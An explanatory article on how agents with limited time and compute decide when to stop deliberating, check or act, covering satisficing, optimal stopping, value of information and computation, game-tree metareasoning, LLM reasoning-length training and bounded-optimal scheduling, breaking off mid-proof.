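# How AI agents should decide under time and compute limits, and when acting without a check is unsafe

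## Acting, checking and waiting: the choice an agent faces

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, editing files, moving money or steering a vehicle. Its time and computing power are limited, so it cannot examine every possible action or confirm everything it relies on before it acts. Economists and statisticians studied the same problem long before such programs existed, mostly for people who had to sell something or settle a question on incomplete evidence. Much of the mathematics for deciding when to stop thinking and act comes from their work.

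An assistant might handle a small firm's bills. A supplier's $2,000 invoice is due today, and the firm will owe a $40 late fee if it doesn't send the money by five o'clock. The assistant has found an account number in an email and filled in the transfer. Sending that transfer is its candidate action, meaning one it is considering but has not taken.

The assistant can send the money now. This would be an unchecked action, because the assistant would rely on its own estimate that the number is right without separately testing what that estimate rests on, and would risk whatever follows if the number is wrong. It can think longer, by rereading the email or comparing other ways to pay, which uses time and computing and may turn up nothing new. It can check, which means taking any step that tests whether the candidate action is correct or safe, such as calling the supplier on a phone number from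 an old contract. The call takes ten minutes of somebody's day, and the person who answers may be mistaken. Or the assistant can decline to pay and accept the default, which is what happens if an agent does nothing new. Here, the default is an unpaid supplier and a $40 fee.

The risk of sending a transfer depends a good deal on whether anyone can reverse it. An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects with a known, small amount of money or effort. A transfer that the bank holds for an hour is reversible for that hour. After that the assistant has committed, meaning it has let the action take effect past the point where it could cancel it for free.

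### Taking the first option that is good enough

An agent can limit its search for an action by fixing a standard in advance and taking the first option that meets it. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon named this satisficing and gave it its first careful treatment. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) starts from the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options, can rank every outcome and can compute which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a simpler scheme in which a person classes outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and takes the first option with a satisfactory outcome.

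Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both count as satisfactory, though any sensible seller would prefer the second. Simon's main reply was that the seller rarely has both offers at once. Offers arrive one after another, and he may have to accept or refuse each before he hears the next, so he needs an "acceptance price" for today.

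This approach can greatly reduce the amount of search needed. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best move. There were about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight for each player, and he had to examine fewer than 100.

Simon's procedure was stricter than the popular idea of "good enough". The agent first picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes *all* fall in that set. The chess player who likes a move still has to go through the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils it. The assistant's transfer does not yet meet this standard, even if it looks fine, because as far as the assistant knows, the money could reach a stranger instead of the supplier. Sending it would be satisfactory in Simon's sense only if something ruled out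 the stranger.

Simon's *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) introduced the word "satisfice" and extended his argument from house sellers to animals. In a later account of that work, which Collins quotes in *Simon's Models of My Life*, Simon described an organism that searches a maze to meet several needs that share no common scale. He said that fairly simple choice rules can keep it alive. He added that natural selection implies only that survivors are fitter than the competitors they beat, which is a much weaker claim than that they are optimal.

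Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* already contained the house seller but left the question of where the standard comes from to a later paper. The published version gives a loose answer and an exact one. The loose answer is that the standard changes over time, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. The exact answer, in the appendix, is that the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected sale price if the seller refuses that day's offers and sets his prices well from the next day on.

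A seller with a deadline can find the lowest offer to accept each day by working backwards from the last day. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and he must sell by the third day. On day three he takes whatever comes, which is worth 0.5 on average, so on day two he should refuse anything below 0.5. Half the time he then gets an offer averaging 0.75, and half the time he waits for day three's average of 0.5, so reaching day two is worth 0.625. He should therefore refuse anything below 0.625 on day one, and his minimum falls as the deadline nears.

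### The best threshold when each offer has a price

Many searches have no deadline but cost money for as long as they continue. In this version of the problem, the seller pays c for each offer, the offers are independent draws from one known distribution, and he wants the largest expected price after expenses. Several statisticians solved it almost simultaneously around 1960, according to *House-Hunting Without Second Moments* (Ferguson and Klass, 2010).

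The derivation in the lecture notes UCLA's *Applications. Markov Models* takes only a few lines. Let a be the expected net return from searching in the best possible way. Once the seller has refused an offer, the money he spent on it is gone and the offers to come look exactly as they did at the start, so carrying on is again worth a. He should accept an offer X if it is at least a and otherwise continue. So the value of the search and the best threshold are the same number, and it satisfies

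a = E[max(X, a)] − c.

Subtracting a from both sides gives

E[max(X − a, 0)] = c.

The left side is the expected amount by which the next offer exceeds the threshold, counting offers below the threshold as zero. If this amount is larger than c, another offer is worth paying for and the threshold is too low. If it is smaller, the threshold is too high. The amount shrinks steadily as a rises, so exactly one threshold makes it equal to c.

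For offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected excess over a is (1 − a)²/2. With c = 0.02 this gives (1 − a)² = 0.04, so a = 0.8. One offer in five reaches 0.8, and the seller sees five offers on average. He accepts at an average of 0.9, has spent 0.1, and keeps 0.8, as the derivation requires. Other thresholds do worse:

| Threshold | Offers seen on average | Average price accepted | Spent on offers | Net return |
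|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

In this example, setting the threshold too high loses more than setting it too low by the same amount. A threshold 0.2 too low loses only as much as one 0.1 too high, and a seller who insists on 0.98 spends slightly more on the search, on average, than the house brings in. In general the threshold here is 1 − √(2c), where c is the cost of getting each offer, so a fourfold rise in that cost, to 0.08, lowers the threshold to 0.6. Letting the seller return to an offer he refused earlier makes no difference, because that offer is still below the threshold.

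The seller takes the first offer that meets a set standard, but he found that standard by optimising, so it is unclear whether he is still satisficing. Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999) criticise this approach in *Satisficing Revisited*. They argue that researchers who add a penalty for computing to the goal and then maximise the total have abandoned Simon's idea for ordinary optimisation with a modified measure, and that they do not explain how an agent in the middle of a task would choose that measure. Simon had a similar worry about his own formula, since it requires nearly complete knowledge of the offers still to come. He thought a seller without that knowledge would start with a high standard, watch what arrives and adjust, without calculating probabilities.

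Deciding how long to think can also lead to a regress, because the agent must presumably decide how long to spend on that decision too. Goodrich and colleagues point to a practical way out, in which someone else sets the standard beforehand. The firm's owner can decide once that transfers under $100 go out without a phone call, and the assistant then only has to compare each transfer with that limit. Programs can also decide as they go whether to keep calculating, by estimating the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the final choice from one more calculation minus the value of the time and computing power it uses.

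### When the agent sees only an estimate

When somebody offers the house seller $16,000, he knows that the offer is worth $16,000. The assistant has an account number that looks right, but it doesn't know whether the transfer is sound, because that depends on facts about the supplier's bank that it has not seen. Most agents are in the assistant's position most of the time. The threshold formula doesn't protect them from this uncertainty, because it only determines whether an option's value is high enough and assumes that the value is known.

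Suppose an agent generates many candidate actions, of which 10% are sound, and applies a quick screen that passes 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 sound ones pass, and so do 45 of the 900 unsound ones. An agent that takes the first candidate to pass will be wrong one time in three, because 45 of the 135 that pass are unsound.

The screen makes both kinds of mistake that a check can make. It rejects 10 sound candidates (false alarms) and passes 45 unsound ones (missed errors). It misses that many errors because so many of the candidates were unsound to begin with. If 90% of the candidates were sound, more than 99% of those that passed the same screen would be sound. So an agent can't judge how far to trust an action that passed from the screen's error rate alone. It also needs to know how good its candidates were before screening.

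Searching longer does not help either. The agent screens seven or eight candidates, on average, before one passes, and the one that passes has a two-thirds chance of being sound, however many were rejected before it. A second screen with the same error rates would raise that chance to about 97% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Rereading the email is not an independent check, because if a fraudster wrote it, the second reading will show the same wrong account number. The phone call relies on something the fraudster probably does not control.

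### When information is worth its price

A check produces information, and a standard way to value information is by the expected gain from the better decisions it leads to. *The Value of Information in War* credits this approach to Ronald Howard of Stanford, who introduced information value theory in 1966. This implies Howard's principle that information is worth getting only if it could change the choice. The University of Illinois course notes for *ECE 307* give the example of hiring an expert. If the client would make the same decision whatever the expert reports, the expected value of the report is zero.

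The war essay gives the example of a man in a $500 suit on a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin it. Going out without an umbrella carries an expected loss of $50, so he should buy a $20 umbrella that would keep the suit dry. A forecast that might move the chance of rain to anywhere between 5% and 30% is worth nothing to him, because even at 5% the expected loss is $25 and he would still buy the umbrella. A perfect forecast would save him the purchase on nine days out of ten, so it is worth $18, and no imperfect forecast can be worth more to him.

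Simon noticed a special case eleven years before Howard. If every outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, a person who has found an action that is certain to have a satisfactory outcome cannot improve his choice by learning more.

The principle rules out a fair number of checks that look diligent. Confirming the amount a third time is useless if the assistant's only real doubt is about the account. Calling the supplier after the bank has released the money is useless for this payment. Calling earlier is also useless if the assistant would send the transfer even after hearing "that isn't our account".

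### Three different costs

Whether a check that could change the choice is worth making depends on three costs. The cost of delay is what the firm loses for each unit of time the assistant spends thinking or checking. The cost of a wrong action is what the firm loses if the transfer goes to someone else's account, which is up to $2,000, less anything the bank recovers. The cost of the default is what the firm loses if the assistant does nothing, here the $40 fee and perhaps some goodwill.

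The house seller's problem includes only the first of these, represented by c. He cannot misjudge an offer, and the UCLA notes rule out declining by requiring him to look at one or more offers and counting never selling as an infinite loss. If offers are evenly spread and c is above 0.5, he expects to lose money by taking part, so a seller who was free to keep his house would keep it.

The same notes bring in the cost of a wrong action with a different problem, in which a statistician must accept one of two hypotheses and pays c per observation. Let τ be the current probability that the second hypothesis is true, L₁ the loss from wrongly rejecting it and L₀ the loss from wrongly accepting it. Stopping after n observations then has an expected total cost of

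min{τL₁, (1 − τ)L₀} + nc.

The statistician should make another observation only while it, together with any that might follow, is expected to reduce the first term by more than it adds to the rest of the sum. The statistician may also stop at n = 0 and decide without observing anything, which is acting without any check.

The default needs separate treatment because it varies so much between settings. An unsent payment stays in the firm's account and costs $40. A car that does nothing new keeps its speed, and if there is a person in the road, declining to act may be the worst option. The effect of delay can also change within a single task. At ten in the morning, a ten-minute call to the supplier takes up ten minutes and does almost no other harm. At five to five, the same call means missing the cut-off, so it costs $40 whatever the supplier answers. If the account number has only a two-in-three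 chance of being right, like a candidate that passed the quick screen, $40 is still far less than the expected loss of about $667 from sending the money unchecked.

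## Game programs that stop searching when more search is not worth its cost

On every turn, a program that plays chess or Othello must choose which continuations to examine and when to stop searching and move. It has full information about the board, but there are far too many continuations to examine them all. Even a very fast program needs to choose well. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5, while Kasparov examined about three a second, according to *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017).

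Game programs traditionally searched in a fixed order to a fixed depth. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, derived a formula for the value of a search step and built an Othello program, MGSS*, that weighed each step's expected benefit against the time it would take. The program moved once no further step seemed worth the time. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when Matheson drew it from Howard's theory of information value and I. J. Good separately proposed it for chess.

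### How the program chose what to examine

A game program searches a tree of positions that starts at the current position and branches with each legal move, alternating between the program's moves and its opponent's. Where the program stops looking ahead, it scores the position with an evaluation function, a quick formula that estimates how good the position is. It then works back to the root, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will pick the lowest. Alpha-beta search, the standard method, does this to a set depth and skips branches that cannot affect the result. For example, if one move is worth 5 and the opponent has a reply that limits the value of a second move to at most 3, the program can skip the other replies to the second move.

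MGSS* grew its tree selectively. At any moment one move looked best, with a score of α. Looking deeper somewhere could change that choice by lifting another move above α, or by dropping the favourite below the runner-up. The program could not know the new score x in advance, but it had a probability distribution p(x) for it, based on statistics from Othello positions. For a step that examines some other move, the expected benefit is

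∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x above α.

The house seller's formula contained the same quantity, the expected excess of the next offer over his threshold. Scores below α count as zero because the program would then play the move it already preferred and lose only the time. The program subtracted a penalty for that time, carried out the step with the highest net value, updated its scores and repeated. When no step had a positive net value, it played the move with the highest score.

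Under this rule, searching a large part of the tree had no value, because no change there could alter the move. The program could rule out those positions with a few comparisons before estimating anything.

MGSS* had to examine all the replies to a position in one step. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a paper from about 1990 that went online in 2013, let the program examine replies one at a time. The program must then estimate a position's value after seeing only some of the replies. Suppose the scores of ten replies are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest of the first six is 0.2. The remaining four would bring the lowest score down to about 0.13 on average, so the program can use 0.13 as its estimate without examining them. Russell pointed out that a few replies are often enough for a good estimate, which he called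 a satisficing effect.

### How it fared against standard search

Russell played the refined program, MGSS2, against an alpha-beta search program that used the same evaluation function. The games began from random positions, and the programs alternated colours.

| Alpha-beta's depth | Wins, MGSS2 to alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
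| 2 | 8 to 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 | about 5 |
| 6 | 6 to 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 | about 61 |

Russell called these results preliminary, and 24 games can't establish much about playing strength. A program exactly as good as its opponent would win at least six games out of eight about one time in seven. Luck is much less likely to explain the difference in the number of positions. But that difference doesn't measure time, and MGSS2 did more work per position because it had to estimate the value of each step. At depth 6, it could spend up to 61 times as long as its opponent on each position and still finish sooner, but at depth 2 the limit was less than five times as long.

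The cost of time in these games was also somewhat artificial. Russell adjusted it for each depth until MGSS2 played at least as well as alpha-beta, so it controlled the amount of search and did not measure the value of a second.

Some of the saving may have come from searching selectively. Korf and Chickering's *Best-First Minimax Search* describes an Othello program that always extends the line of play that currently determines the score at the root. The program doesn't estimate what a search step is worth, and it takes about as long per position as alpha-beta, yet it too beat alpha-beta at moderate depths. Unlike this selection rule, Russell and Wefald's approach also provides a reason to stop searching.

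### The value of computation

The same reasoning applies to any agent that can calculate before it acts. Let b be the agent's present beliefs, U(a) the payoff of an action a, and b′ the beliefs it will hold after a calculation c. The value of computation is

VOC(c, b) = E[maxₐ E(U(a) | b′)] − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) − cost(c).

The first term is the expected payoff of the action the agent would choose after the calculation, averaged over the results the calculation might give. The second is the expected payoff of the action it would choose now. The agent carries out the calculation with the highest value and acts when no calculation has a positive value.

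Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Without further calculation, the agent should take the first action. If a calculation would reveal whether the second action gives 1, the agent would take that action in 40% of cases and the first action in the rest. Its expected reward would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, a gain of 0.2, so the calculation is worth doing if the time and compute it uses are worth less than 0.2. If they are worth 0.05, the value of computation is 0.15.

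Few calculations are that conclusive. One that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, raises the expected payoff only to 0.6, which is half the gain from a conclusive calculation. One that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because it could never give the agent a reason to switch. Even after a favourable answer, the second action would succeed with probability 0.5, which is no better than the certain payoff of 0.5.

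The formula depends on two assumptions that are easier to accept in Othello than elsewhere. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter in Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, states the first, which is that the cost of thinking depends only on how long it takes, whichever action follows. This is reasonable for a player waiting to move but not for a driver, because a second's delay may make braking useless while leaving swerving as good as before.

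The second assumption is that the agent's beliefs are sound. The formula measures improvement by the agent's own estimates, and Callaway and colleagues note that these match the real payoff on average only if the agent's model is unbiased. MGSS2 tested each move against possible replies but scored every resulting position with the same evaluation function. If that function consistently overrated some kind of position, the program could stop searching because its estimates strongly favored a bad move. A negative value of computation is therefore weak evidence that the chosen action is safe, though a positive one is still a reason to keep thinking.

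### Why looking one step ahead stops too soon

MGSS* valued each search step as if it were the last before the move. Russell and Wefald called this the single-step assumption and showed in the same paper that it does not hold in general. A small change to the example shows the problem. The first action is still worth 0.5 for certain, but the second is now worth 1 only if two independent hidden conditions both hold, each with probability 0.45. The agent can investigate either condition, which subtracts 0.03 from its total.

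The second action initially has about a 0.2 chance of paying off. Finding that one condition holds raises the chance to 0.45, which is still below 0.5, so the agent would take the certain payoff whether or not the condition holds. Investigating either condition alone therefore cannot change the agent's choice and has a one-step value of −0.03, so an agent that looks only one step ahead stops immediately.

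Learning about both conditions would be worthwhile. Both hold in 20.25% of cases, so the agent's expected payoff would be 0.2025 × 1 + 0.7975 × 0.5, or about 0.601. That is 0.101 more than it gets by stopping, and the two investigations together reduce the payoff by at most 0.06.

Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. She can run simulations of the damage, but a missed disaster would be so harmful that one reassuring simulation would not persuade her to leave people where they are, though two or more might. A rule that considers only the benefit of one more simulation would have her order the evacuation without running any. The same kind of rule can be dangerous when an agent already favours a risky action. If the agent would need two pieces of bad news to change its mind, the rule would have it act without looking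 for any.

### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

Hay and colleagues fix this by treating thinking as a sequential decision problem, in which each choice affects the choices available later. The state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. In every state, the agent can run another calculation, which subtracts c from its return, or stop and take the action that looks best. If it stops after N calculations, its net return is the expected value of that action minus cN. It should choose the policy with the highest expected net return.

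The agent can solve the two-condition example by working backwards, as the house seller did from his last day. Once it has found that the first condition holds, investigating the second gives an expected payoff of 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725, or 0.695 after subtracting 0.03 for the investigation. If the first condition fails, the agent stops with 0.5. Starting the investigation is therefore worth 0.45 × 0.695 + 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.03, or about 0.558, which is more than the 0.5 from acting at once. Investigating remains better as long as the amount subtracted for each investigation is less than about 0.07.

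Hay and colleagues also proved that an agent following the one-step rule never continues calculating when it would be better to stop, though it may stop too early or pick the wrong calculation. They further showed that the expected number of calculations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. If knowing everything relevant would be worth 0.2 and c is 0.01, the agent should run no more than 20 calculations on average.

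On a particular occasion the agent may run many more simulations. In one example, it compares an action that succeeds half the time with another whose success rate is either one third or two thirds. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the agent should keep simulating the second action as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by no more than one. They can stay that close for any number of simulations, though a long run is very unlikely. The agent may therefore use more computation than the decision was worth. Continuing is still the best policy, because the computation already used can't be recovered and the next simulation is as useful as the first.

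Finding an exact solution often takes too much computation, so Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise called the blinkered policy. It considers any number of further calculations, as long as they all concern the same action. This is enough for the two-condition example, since both conditions concern the second action. In tests with 25 possible actions, the blinkered policy clearly did better than the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single calculation could change its choice.

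Hay and colleagues also tried a related method in Go, using a strong program called Pachi on a small board. Pachi's usual search, UCT, chooses which moves to simulate with a rule designed for slot machines, where every trial wins or loses real money. A simulated game takes the same computation whether it goes well or badly, so the rule avoids poor-looking moves more than it should. It also doesn't determine when to stop. They replaced the rule for choosing which of the immediately available moves to simulate. Their version stopped when its estimate of the benefit of another simulation fell below a threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per turn, it won 64% of its games against the original.

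When a program can save simulations for later turns, running one now means losing whatever it would have been worth later. Russell's experiment had no such clear definition of what is lost by thinking longer. But Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate this loss accurately, and they found a workable threshold by playing trial games.

### Deciding how to think also takes time

Estimating the value of each calculation also takes time, so the agent must decide how long to spend deciding, and that decision takes time too. This regress would matter little if choosing calculations were always easy.

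Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), studied how an agent should use a fixed amount of time for thinking or testing. They proved that three versions of this problem are at least NP-hard, so no known method solves every case without the work growing explosively as the problem gets larger. In one version, the agent must choose which of several actions to evaluate first. This version remains NP-hard even when a single step reveals an action's value and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1.

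Their example of a robot at the edge of a gap gives some idea of why. The gap is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1, but a wrong guess destroys the robot, so it walks away for 0 unless it is certain. It has three imperfect tests:

- Being inside a building proves that the gap is a staircase, though only half of staircases are indoors.
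- Hearing a dropped object land rules out a canyon, and silence rules out a staircase.
- Being able to walk around the gap also rules out a canyon.

With time for one test, the robot should check whether it is indoors, since neither of the other tests is enough on its own. This gives an expected payoff of 1/3. With time for two tests, it should drop the object first and let the result decide the second test, which raises the expected payoff to 5/12. If it checks whether it is indoors first, the second test adds nothing and the expected payoff stays at 1/3. A good plan for a short deadline may therefore be a bad start to a longer plan, so the agent has to compare whole plans.

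Conitzer and Sandholm did not intend their results as an argument against this kind of reasoning. The results concern the worst cases, and they leave open what happens when an agent has no fixed limit on thinking but loses something the longer it thinks. When an agent divides its time among several problems and each extra minute on a problem helps less than the one before, the best division is quick to find. Similarly, Callaway and colleagues point out that the one-step rule is optimal when calculations have diminishing returns. The difficulty comes mostly from thinking that achieves nothing until several steps are complete, as with the two hidden conditions.

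The best reply to the regress is that an agent can do most of this work in advance. Russell's program looked up many of its probability distributions in tables prepared beforehand. He also suggested that a program could learn what a type of calculation is worth by recording how much such calculations improved past decisions.

Callaway and colleagues developed this into a general method. Their program estimates the value of a calculation from a few quantities that are fairly easy to compute. The main ones are the benefit if this calculation were the last, which usually underestimates the value, and the benefit of knowing everything, which usually overestimates it. Training sets the weights on these quantities and on the penalty for calculating. In one test, the program predicted which of two outcomes was more likely, scoring 1 if right and -1 if wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces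 of evidence, each of which lowered its score. Its learned rule scored at most 5.19% below the best possible policy and, averaged across the penalties they tried, beat the one-step rule by 20.3%.

Callaway and colleagues also calculated the exact value of gathering another piece of evidence in this task, and fitted a weighted sum of the same quantities to it. When the penalty for each piece of evidence was 0.001, the best fit gave more weight to the benefit of knowing everything than to the one-step benefit. When the penalty was 0.1, a second step was rarely worth taking, so the one-step benefit alone matched the exact value and the benefit of knowing everything got no weight.

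Learning in advance moves computation into training more than it eliminates it. For the prediction task, the program needed 500 rounds of training with 2,500 practice problems in each, which makes sense only for an agent that will face the same kind of decision many times. Callaway and colleagues also report that, in a simulated version of the tornado problem, the benefit of their method more than made up for its running time. A rule learned on one kind of problem may still stop at the wrong time on another.

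### Training language models to reason for less

A language model usually does better on a hard question if it writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer. Each token it writes, roughly a word or part of a word, costs computing time, so the length of the chain poses the same problem as the depth of a game search. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used the value of computation to train models to write shorter chains. For a question x with correct answer y, a chain z earns the reward

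log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z).

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The last is a penalty for writing the chain, with γ set to 0.1. The model wrote four chains for each training question, and the method trained the original model on those with above-average rewards. The researchers repeated this five times. Because the reward applies to a whole chain, a first step that is useless alone can still be rewarded for what it leads to, which avoids the fault in the one-step rule.

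Tests of the method used two small models from Meta's Llama family and questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic. The main comparison was with STaR, an earlier method that also trains a model on its own reasoning but rewards only correct answers.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, prompted with examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama 3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
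| Llama 3B, value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 8B, prompted with examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama 8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 8B, value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

With the new method, the smaller model used 23% fewer tokens than with STaR, and the larger one used 32% fewer. The gains in accuracy over STaR are within the margins of error, so it is safer to conclude only that the models reasoned more briefly and did no worse. They also shortened their reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones, so they had learned something about when reasoning helps, as well as to write less overall.

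The trained models do not apply Russell and Wefald's stopping rule when they answer a question. The reward depends on the correct answer, which is available only in training, so a model in use relies on the habits it learned there. Training also compared each chain only with the other three for the same question, so it could favour the better ones but never directly tested whether any of them was worth writing. The penalty per token was constant, which suits a model that nobody is waiting for. If a model's surroundings change while it reasons, the harm from further delay depends on the moment.

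In a later revision, De Sabbata and colleagues compare this approach with large reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning before every answer. They observe that this training often increases the computation used on every question, however simple, and that in some systems the user sets a reasoning budget in advance. Such a budget avoids the regress in the same way as the owner's $100 limit on unchecked transfers, but the user has to judge how hard a question is before the model starts working on it.

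## A mail-sorting machine designed around its deadline

An automatic mail sorter photographs an envelope, reads the zip code and drops the letter into the matching bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has moved the current one, the two jam, so doing nothing is a bad default. Instead of guessing, the machine can drop the letter into a reject bin. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) uses this machine to study how a designer should allow for the time that reading takes. The Othello program worked out during play whether another calculation was worth the time, but the mail sorter's designer settles this by choosing the program before the first letter arrives.

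### The best program for a particular machine

The textbook ideal is perfect rationality, in which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, given what it has perceived. Let f be a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of perceptions, and let V(f, E) be its expected payoff in a range of environments E. A perfectly rational agent follows the rule

f* = argmax V(f, E), over all rules f.

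This formula doesn't account for the limits of the machine doing the computing. A best chess move exists as soon as the opponent has played, but no real computer can find it at that instant. A program could search until it finds that move, but Russell and Subramanian note that this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It could also look for the best series of calculations for each decision, but finding that series is often harder than solving the original problem.

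Russell and Subramanian therefore compare programs. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that the machine M can run.

Here V depends on what the machine does and when, so slow thinking lowers the payoff without a separate penalty. Some program always meets this standard. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules, though nobody knows which one.

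A bounded-optimal sorter can still put a letter in the wrong bin when a slower program would have read the address correctly. It is bounded-optimal because no other program on that machine performs better on average over all letters.

### When the deadline is known

Russell and Subramanian treat each recognition program as a black box with a run time and a quality, which is the expected payoff of acting on its answer. A correct bin is worth 1 and a wrong bin 0, so quality equals accuracy. Rejecting a letter takes no time and is worth something in between. Suppose the designer has these options:

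| Option | Run time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 seconds | 0.20 |
| Quick | 1 second | 0.60 |
| Medium | 3 seconds | 0.85 |
| Slow | 5 seconds | 0.95 |

If the next letter always comes after exactly four seconds, the designer should install Medium alone. Quick would have time to run first, but Medium's answer would replace Quick's without testing it, so Quick would add nothing. In general, the best design for a known deadline is the single most accurate program that finishes in time.

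A single program is also best if there is no deadline but each second of run time lowers the result's value by a fixed amount c. The designer then picks the program with the highest quality minus c times its run time. When c is 0.1, that program is Medium, with a net value of 0.55, and when c is 0.02, it is Slow, with 0.85.

### When the deadline could come at any moment

Letters usually arrive irregularly. Suppose the next one is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten seconds, and a signal announces it. The machine runs its programs in a fixed order and, at the signal, acts on the answer from the best program that has finished. If none has finished, it rejects the current letter. To calculate the expected payoff, multiply each option's quality by the probability that it is the best one available when the signal comes, then add the results.

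With all three programs in order, Quick finishes after one second, Medium after four and Slow after nine. The machine therefore rejects 10% of letters, acts on Quick's answer for 30%, on Medium's for 50% and on Slow's for 10%. Its expected payoff is

0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.72.

The same calculation for the other sequences gives:

| Programs, in order | Expected payoff per letter |
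|---|---|
| Quick | 0.560 |
| Slow | 0.575 |
| Medium | 0.655 |
| Medium, Slow | 0.675 |
| Quick, Slow | 0.700 |
| Quick, Medium | 0.710 |
| Quick, Medium, Slow | 0.720 |

Quick delays the other programs by a second, but it gives the machine something to act on while they run. The delay is worthwhile because Quick is very accurate for its run time. In Russell and Subramanian's small example, programs that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and rejecting is worth nothing. Running all three in order is worth 0.25, the same as running the five-second program alone. Quality in that example is proportional to run time, so an early answer gains only as much as it loses by delaying the next program.

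Russell and Subramanian proved that at least one optimal sequence runs its programs in order of increasing accuracy, and that adding a more accurate program at the end never makes a sequence worse. With 40 programs, there are still about a trillion sequences in this order, but the designer can find the best one by building a table of the best partial sequences.

They tested this in a simulation with 40 recognition programs whose accuracy rose quickly with run time and then levelled off. At around six letters a minute, where both did best, the best sequence of programs did about 7% better than the best single program. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. The accuracies and arrival times came from formulas, so the 7% gain from good scheduling applies when the designer's assumptions are exactly right.

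Without the signal, the machine would have to choose between acting early on a poor answer and risking a jam. Russell and Subramanian compare this to a researcher who keeps improving a paper while a rival might publish first, but they do not solve this case.

### Getting an answer from a program that cannot be interrupted

The sorter's sequence is an anytime algorithm, which improves its answer as it runs and returns the best one so far when interrupted. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance. For example, a route planner given an hour might spend the first fifty minutes building a map, so an interruption after forty minutes would leave it with no route. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) point out in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* that contract algorithms are often easier to build and maintain.

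An agent can make any contract algorithm interruptible by running it for 1 unit of time, then starting again with 2 units, then 4, then 8, and so on. It keeps the answer from the longest finished run. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) credits the method to a 1991 paper by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein. If the agent is interrupted at any point after the first unit, the longest finished run will have taken more than a quarter of the elapsed time.

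The proof is short. A run of length 2ᵏ ends at time

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1.

Suppose the last run to finish before an interruption at time t has length 2ᵏ. The next run is twice as long and would have ended at 2ᵏ⁺² − 1, so t is less than 4 × 2ᵏ. The finished run is therefore longer than t/4. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends. At 14.9 units, for example, the 8-unit run is almost complete, but the agent has to use the answer from the 4-unit run.

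Making each run twice as long as the one before gives the strongest guarantee. If each run is instead a times as long, the elapsed time can reach a²/(a − 1) times the longest finished run. This ratio has its minimum of 4 at a = 2, and is 4.5 at both a = 1.5 and a = 3.

No irregular pattern does better either. Suppose some schedule kept the elapsed time to at most r times the longest finished run, with r below 4. Let Sᵢ be the total time when run i ends, so that run i has length Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁. An interruption just before run i + 1 ends then requires

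Sᵢ₊₁ ≤ r(Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁).

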